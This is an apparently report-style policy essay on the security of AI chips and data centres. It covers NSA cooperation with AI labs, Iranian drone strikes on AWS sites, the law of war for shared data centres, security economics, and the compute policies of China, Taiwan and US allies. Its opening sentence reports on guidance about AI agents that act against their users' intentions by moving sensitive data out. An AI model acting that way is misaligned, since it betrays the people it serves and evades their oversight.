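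The centre was still working in October, when NSA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents that act outside their users' intentions, for example by moving sensitive data out of a company's systems. The guidance is advisory, and its ten practices cover a threat that guards and staff checks would miss, because the system leaking the data may be the one the company is trying to protect.

A dispute over cryptography has since raised doubts about how voluntary such cooperation is. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive AI work on codes, and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. Laboratories had reportedly paused some research under pressure from the agency. The NSA denied slowing technology down (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026), but did not say whether it had asked for a pause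 (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). VandeHei (2026) compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. A company that wants the NSA's warnings about spies may find it hard to refuse the agency's other requests.

### Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Kahn (2026) counts all three as struck, but Amazon, quoted by Fortune (2026), described only the two in the Emirates as "directly struck". Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed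 military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply. A fire led Emirati authorities to cut electricity to a group of AWS data centres, and Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. Customers lost access to rented computing, storage and databases, and the outages affected banks and payment services.

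AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The attack disabled two of the three Emirati zones, so a customer with copies in two zones chosen at random had a one-in-three chance of losing both. Separate zones work well against accidents, which seldom hit two at once, but an enemy can attack them together.

### Should companies put AI chips within range of an enemy?

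A cloud company that loses accelerators in a war has to replace them from TSMC's production lines, which are fully booked. It can't copy them to another continent beforehand, as a bank can with its records. A hall of 10,000 GPUs contains $500 million of equipment, at $50,000 for each GPU and its share of the server. An Iranian Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, by outside estimates.

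This risk matters for agreements to build large AI data centres in the Gulf. Dubai is less than 200 kilometres from the Iranian coast, so air defences there have little time to react. US export officials have focused on whether chips abroad might reach China. They could also ask who would defend the data centres, and whether the US government would feel obliged to help.

Spreading chips over many small sites would limit the damage from one strike but give thieves more places to break in. A developer could train its best models at home and put chips abroad only to serve customers there. That would protect the most valuable cluster, though copies of finished models would still be at risk.

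### Is a shared data centre a lawful target?

Under the law of war, a building that serves both civilians and armed forces is subject to the same tests as any other building. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows an attacker to target an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but most governments treat these tests as binding on everyone.

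A data centre that runs software for choosing targets would probably meet both tests, but one that only stores an army's payroll records probably would not. The Pentagon's legal manual defines military targets more broadly, to include some objects that merely sustain an enemy's war effort. Many lawyers reject that definition, which would make it easier for an enemy to justify bombing an American cloud company.

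Even if a data centre is a lawful target, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Deaths at a hospital that loses its computer systems could count if the attacker could foresee them, though lawyers disagree about how indirect a harm can be and still count. A day without mobile banking probably would not count.

These rules are hard to apply to the March attack without knowing what the data centres were used for. The US military uses AWS but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Iran admitted aiming at Amazon, but that doesn't establish that those particular data centres were used for military work.

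Governments can reduce the danger by keeping military computing in separate buildings away from civilians, and the protocol requires them to do so as far as feasible. The US Army's plan to lease land for commercial data centres at nine bases would do the opposite by putting civilian servers beside obvious military targets.

### Who should pay?

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues that market forces will not produce enough security on their own (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The basic problem is that a company loses only part of what a theft costs the country. If a measure reduces the chance of theft by d, and a theft would cost the company L and everyone else S, then:

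Value to the company: d × L

Value to the country: d × (L + S)

With invented figures of 10% for d, $5 billion for L and $20 billion for S, the measure is worth $0.5 billion to the company and $2.5 billion to the country. If it costs $1 billion, the company will sensibly refuse to buy it, even though the country would gain from it.

The government could close this gap with money or with rules. Nvidia's data centre business takes in more than $1 billion a day, so it hardly needs a subsidy for better security, but smaller cloud companies might. The NSA already offers defence contractors free cybersecurity resources, and section 4(c) makes similar help possible for AI companies. Public money is easiest to justify for things only a state can do, such as air defence and counter-espionage. But if taxpayers covered every risk, companies would have less reason to avoid dangerous sites.

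### Who should hear about a breach?

US rules on reporting cyberattacks leave gaps. A company listed on a US stock exchange must normally disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Defence contractors have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about breaches that affect sensitive defence information. Neither rule clearly covers the theft of model weights from an unlisted AI company if no defence data is taken. Under Biden's 2023 order, developers would at least have had to tell officials how they protected their weights, but Trump revoked it.

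Officials want to know about break-ins quickly, because a thief could be running a stolen model within days. Companies worry that a report could lead to lawsuits or lost government contracts, and publishing the details could show other attackers what worked. A confidential report to the government, followed by a public summary once the company has fixed the weakness, would address most of these concerns. Companies would still have to trust the NSA, which collects intelligence as well as protecting against spies.

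### Are voluntary arrangements enough?

Voluntary cooperation works well for sharing threat intelligence, since a company that hears about a planned attack has a strong reason to act. It works less well for expensive precautions, because if several companies have similar models, a foreign state only needs to steal from the one with the weakest security.

A common standard would make those weaknesses easier to see. IAPS found no standard specifically for AI data centres and proposed writing one in stages, which governments could use in purchasing and export rules. The US standards agency, NIST, has since published a first draft of its analysis and recommendations, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). NIST (2026) also scheduled workshop talks in July on standards for SL3 and SL5. A separate group is developing an SL5 standard with more than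 50 participants, including chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

Officials could make such a standard binding without a new law for the whole industry. The Pentagon could require it in cloud contracts, the Army could add it to leases, and BIS could make it a condition of large chip exports. Companies that refused would lose government business or access to some foreign markets, but could still sell to everyone else. A standard enforced this way would not cover a developer that trains its models in the United States and does no government work, even if its weights were among the most valuable in the country.

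## How do China, Taiwan and US allies manage the same problem?

Other governments also rely on privately owned chips and data centres, but most depend on foreign companies that are subject to American law. China, Britain, the European Union, Japan and the Gulf states all want more control over the computing they use. Taiwan already has the most important chip factories and worries about losing them.

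| Government | Main fear | What it owns or funds | How defence bodies reach chip companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A US embargo, or hidden controls in US chips | Chip funds, including a stake in SMIC | Tenders, often through middlemen |
| Taiwan | Invasion, blockade, or losing its importance to allies | About 6% of TSMC | Mainly through civilian ministries and security law |
| Britain | Dependence on foreign computing | Research supercomputers and a small military chip plant | Cloud contracts and direct ownership of the plant |
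| European Union | Dependence on US technology | Up to €10 billion for AI data centres | Through national ministries, since the EU has no army |
| Japan | An interruption to chip supplies | Subsidies and shares in the chip maker Rapidus | Mainly through the economy ministry |
| Gulf states | Losing US permission to buy chips | State-backed AI companies | Senior officials also chair the companies |

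### Military-civil fusion in China

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of opening civilian technology and infrastructure to the armed forces, and some military technology to civilian companies. In 2017, President Xi Jinping set up a commission to run it. The latest official version is in chapter 56 of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, where Chinese leaders promise to "improve the channel for military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from civilians (English translation from WKO, Austria's federal economic chamber).

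They also promise that all major infrastructure will meet national defence requirements. If officials apply this to large data centres, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) will have a say in how companies build them, which the Pentagon generally lacks. A 2010 mobilisation law also lets the Chinese state requisition civilian property in an emergency, a power the US Defense Production Act lost in 1953.

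The policy has worked less smoothly than its name suggests. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang takes the repetition of similar promises in successive plans as a sign that earlier reforms disappointed. The PLA's own newspaper warned in 2019 that civilian participation was slow or had stalled in some regions. In 2025, officials were still trying to simplify how civilian suppliers are certified.

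However, civilian companies also win military work. CSET, the technology policy centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,560 winners it identified, 338 had won at least two contracts. Close to three-quarters of those 338 had no declared state ownership, although state-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the PLA remained important. Public notices leave out secret contracts, so the true mix could differ.

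### State money for SMIC and Huawei

China funds its chip makers mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which dates from 2014. Its third phase began in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), and the finance ministry holds about 17% of it (TechNode, 2024). That is more than the $39 billion the US CHIPS Act provided for factories, but it will not all arrive at once. The state-owned China Construction Bank, for example, has ten years to pay in its 21.5 billion yuan (Caixin Global, 2024). The state also draws on long-term savings. In July 2026 the insurer China Life planned to supply almost all of a new 5 billion yuan chip fund (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*).

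The Big Fund became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's leading foundry, in June 2026. Cao (2026), in *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*, explains that SMIC bought out the other owners of a Beijing subsidiary, including the fund, with new SMIC shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion). The fund exchanged its stake in a factory for a stake in the whole company, so the deal itself added no production. The US and Chinese governments now each hold shares in their country's leading foundry company.

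Beijing also guarantees customers for Chinese chips. In late 2025 it told new data centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) adds that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

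Huawei is the main beneficiary. According to Tom's Hardware, it expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Nvidia's data centre business takes in that much in about ten days. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's newest chips at less than 1% of what its US competitors produce. That may be too low, since by one measure Huawei had about 3% of shipments in late 2025, though that is still a small share.

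Money is no longer the main constraint on Chinese chip designers. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that they are still badly short of advanced manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and packaging. The new US rule on remote access has still increased demand for their chips. *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says Tencent might move up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget, which was at least 30 billion yuan. Half of 30 billion yuan is about $2.2 billion, nearly a fifth of Huawei's expected AI chip revenue this year.

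Chinese factories may not be able to fill those orders. SMIC has had trouble expanding, and TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. Three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the US rule sets back everyone in China.

### Why China distrusts American chips

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20, China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company over suspected security risks in the chip. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and supply supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It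 also cited unnamed US experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

An Nvidia spokesperson said the company's chips have no "backdoors" that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's August statement against built-in controls.

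A seller's denial is weak evidence, but the regulator's notice offered no technical proof. China has more reason to worry about future chips, because Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported chips. Trump showed a similar distrust of American suppliers in the vendor-control clause of NSPM-11.

Security probably isn't Beijing's only motive. In July 2026 it told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers of the more powerful H200 if they stated how many they wanted and why. The total might be under 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). 200,000 H200s would equal about 1.3% of the world's AI compute in January 2026. If officials believed American chips contained a kill switch, they would presumably ban them from important data centres, whereas a quota also makes sense as a way to protect Huawei.

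The first H200s arrived in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) think Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Beijing wants to decide for itself when Chinese companies stop using American chips. That fits its commerce ministry's threat in November to take countermeasures if Washington enforced its curbs on remote access (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

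### Does the Chinese military use Nvidia chips?

Procurement records show that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has asked for Nvidia chips. WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records, examined more than 3,800 tenders and found that PLA units and academies named specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, according to The Wire China. The A100 was legal to export to China until 2022 and the A800 until 2023, so some of the requests may have broken no US rule.

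The tender and award records do not show whether controlled chips reached the military, because a tender shows only what a unit wanted and an award shows only who promised to supply it. In WireScreen's own summary, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) nevertheless claims that the PLA "continued acquiring" the chips and that controls did not stop its access. That is plausible, given the smuggling.

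In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report finding hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware, some of them quite specific. A PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In 2024, another unit wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't tell from the records how much American-designed hardware the PLA uses. Many tenders also require domestic technology.

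Nvidia calls it "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and says China has more than enough domestic chips for military use. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the chip shortage at Chinese technology companies, though the PLA needs far fewer chips than they do and could demand priority. The Wire China also reports that about a fifth of Nvidia's partners in China had tried to supply blacklisted or PLA-linked organisations. Nvidia replied that joining its partner network does not mean a company receives its products.

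The PLA more certainly benefits from American chips indirectly, by using Chinese AI models trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick found tenders for systems that use DeepSeek's models to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. DeepSeek, like most Chinese developers, trained its models on American-designed chips. The Wire China cites an Epoch AI finding that over 90% of 130 language models released in China from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

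Checking only military buyers therefore can't keep the benefits of American computing from the PLA, which can adopt models that civilian companies have already trained. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* concludes that looser export controls would help China develop military AI. That seems right, but the size of the effect is unknown. Having to use last year's model may put an army at only a slight disadvantage in translation or document analysis, but at a large one in hacking.

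### Does TSMC deter an invasion of Taiwan?

The idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack is called the "silicon shield". The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase in a 2001 book, and President Tsai Ing-wen used it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. Supporters argue that China would damage its own economy by stopping TSMC's production, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend factories it can't replace.

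The first argument has weakened, because US rules already keep Chinese companies from buying many of TSMC's most advanced chips. TSMC is steering some Chinese designers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old. The more chips Washington denies China, the less China would lose if TSMC stopped production. China would still suffer from a worldwide chip shortage, since its factories put Taiwanese chips into much of what they export.

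Beijing's aims may also have little to do with chips. Chinese leaders commit to "national reunification" in chapter 60 of the five-year plan and connect it with national rejuvenation. The chapter covers trade and investment across the Taiwan Strait but does not mention semiconductors. Leaders who see unification as a historic duty might accept a severe economic loss to achieve it.

Some people fear that the factories could instead tempt China to invade. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, answered in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of equipment, materials and software. This is a convincing argument that China could not capture working factories, but China could still gain by denying the chips to the United States. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the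 factories itself if China invaded. Doing so would leave China with no factories to capture, but it would also wreck Taiwan's economy, so China might not believe the threat.

The argument about American help is stronger, but a US president might still decide not to fight, reasoning that war with China would destroy the supply of chips anyway. The long peace does not prove that the shield works, since China also did not invade in the decades before TSMC existed. The shield probably makes war more damaging for everyone without being the deciding factor.

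### How much can TSMC move abroad?

Taiwan restricts the export of its newest manufacturing processes. In late 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which TSMC's foreign plants must stay two generations behind its best technology at home. TSMC was then starting mass production at 2 nanometres in Taiwan. Its Arizona plant complied because it was making 4-nanometre chips, which belong to the 5-nanometre generation. When TSMC introduces a new generation at home, the rule allows more advanced production abroad.

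Taiwan's government also has some direct influence over TSMC. It put up almost half of the company's original capital in 1987, and a state fund still owns about 6%. A national security law protects key chip technology, and in August 2025 prosecutors used it to charge three people over the theft of 2-nanometre chip secrets. These powers belong mostly to civilian ministries and prosecutors, not the armed forces.

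The US government wants much more chip production to move from Taiwan to America. TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion in March 2025, under the threat of tariffs. That September, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that half of the chips America needs be made there. Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice-premier, rejected the idea. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in American production in return for lower tariffs. Lutnick then spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain, which Cheng called impossible.

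New plants in Arizona would protect American users if war stopped production in Taiwan, but they would also give Washington less reason to prevent that war. Taiwan can't simply refuse to let production move abroad, because it depends on the United States for weapons and diplomatic support. Keeping the newest processes at home while moving older ones abroad is a reasonable compromise for Taiwan, but for the Pentagon it means that the most advanced chips will keep coming from the place most exposed to attack.

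### Britain and the European Union

In 2025, Britain promised up to £2 billion for public computing, including up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Its largest AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and serves researchers. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as powerful as an H100, which together equalled less than 0.04% of the world's AI compute in January 2026. For defence, the government relies more on American cloud companies, and in September 2025 it announced a £400 million contract with Google for an isolated military cloud.

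In 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence paid £20 million for a factory in County Durham that makes gallium arsenide chips for fighter jets and other equipment, after the factory lost its largest commercial customer. The purchase gives the ministry full control over the supply of a few specialised parts, but it could not buy control of a leading-edge foundry in the same way.

The EU has the biggest public programme in Europe. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build at least seven "AI gigafactories", or very large AI data centres. The EU and national governments will provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The Commission raised the number of gigafactories from five after strong interest from member states and expects to choose the winners in early 2027 (Euronext).

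Shelton (2026), in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*, converts the €30 billion to $34 billion. If half of that bought GPUs and servers at $50,000 for each GPU:

$17 billion ÷ $50,000 = 340,000 GPUs

Seven sites would get about 49,000 GPUs each. If all the GPUs were Blackwell Ultras, they would have as much computing power as 850,000 H100s, or nearly 6% of the world's AI compute in January 2026. That share will be much smaller by the time the sites open. The whole budget is less than a tenth of the $350 billion of chips that OpenAI's Ohio campus might eventually need.

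The gigafactories are meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, yet the European Commission has signed letters of intent for the hardware with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. It hopes steady demand will encourage companies to design AI processors in Europe and manufacture them there "in due course". The intended users include start-ups, researchers and government agencies. That wording could cover defence ministries, but it doesn't reserve any capacity for them.

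### Japan and the Gulf states

Japan is spending more on making chips than on public AI computing. The government plans about ¥2.9 trillion (roughly $19 billion) of support for Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. The government has also bought shares, including one that lets it veto major decisions. If Rapidus succeeded, Japan would have an advanced foundry of its own, but the company licenses its process from IBM and has no record of making chips in volume.

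Japan's economy ministry offered five companies up to ¥72.5 billion in subsidies for computing in 2024, and a national research institute runs a machine with 6,128 Nvidia H200s. These computing resources serve companies and researchers. The Defence Ministry's first AI policy, published the same year, lists target detection and command among its priorities, but it does not entitle the armed forces to use the subsidised machines.

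The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy but need American permission to buy the chips. The Emirati company G42 is building a 1-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, as part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $10 billion project with AMD in 2025. That November the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

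Security officials in the Gulf have unusually close ties to computing companies. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs G42, and Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs Humain. Neither company has announced plans to set aside capacity for the armed forces, but their governments could probably ask for it without a contract. The governments have much less influence over the companies' suppliers. G42 had to remove Huawei equipment and cut its ties with China before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

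### What does "sovereign compute" secure?

Governments use the term "sovereign compute" for AI computing that they can control under their own laws, usually because the machines are inside their borders. A government can inspect a data centre on its territory, guard it, and order the operator to serve the army or hospitals first. A US ally that relies on rented capacity in Virginia has none of these powers over the data centres there.

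The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. In June 2025 a French senator asked a Microsoft executive whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. The executive said he could not, but added that this had never happened. Using a local operator, or encryption keys that only the customer holds, would reduce the risk of US access.

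Foreign chips bring a slower kind of dependence. Suppose that the United States stopped supplying a country, that 5% of the country's chips failed each year, and that computing elsewhere doubled annually. All three figures are invented. After four years:

Chips still working: 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

Computing elsewhere: 2⁴ = 16 times as much

The country would still have most of its original capacity, but its capacity relative to the rest of the world would have fallen to about 5% of its former level. It would also get no new drivers or security fixes from the chip's designer.

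Sovereign compute suits defence better than industrial competition. An army with open model weights on its own isolated machines could keep analysing images or translating messages for years after an embargo, while a company trying to train frontier models would fall behind within months. Yet most public spending on computing power in Britain, the EU and Japan goes to machines for research and business.

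Buying from AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia would protect the EU if one supplier failed or raised its prices, but it would do little against a US export ban, which could cover all three at once. Europe's best protection against a ban may be ASML, since American companies can't get advanced chips without its machines. But a European embargo on those machines would eventually reduce the supply of chips to Europe too.
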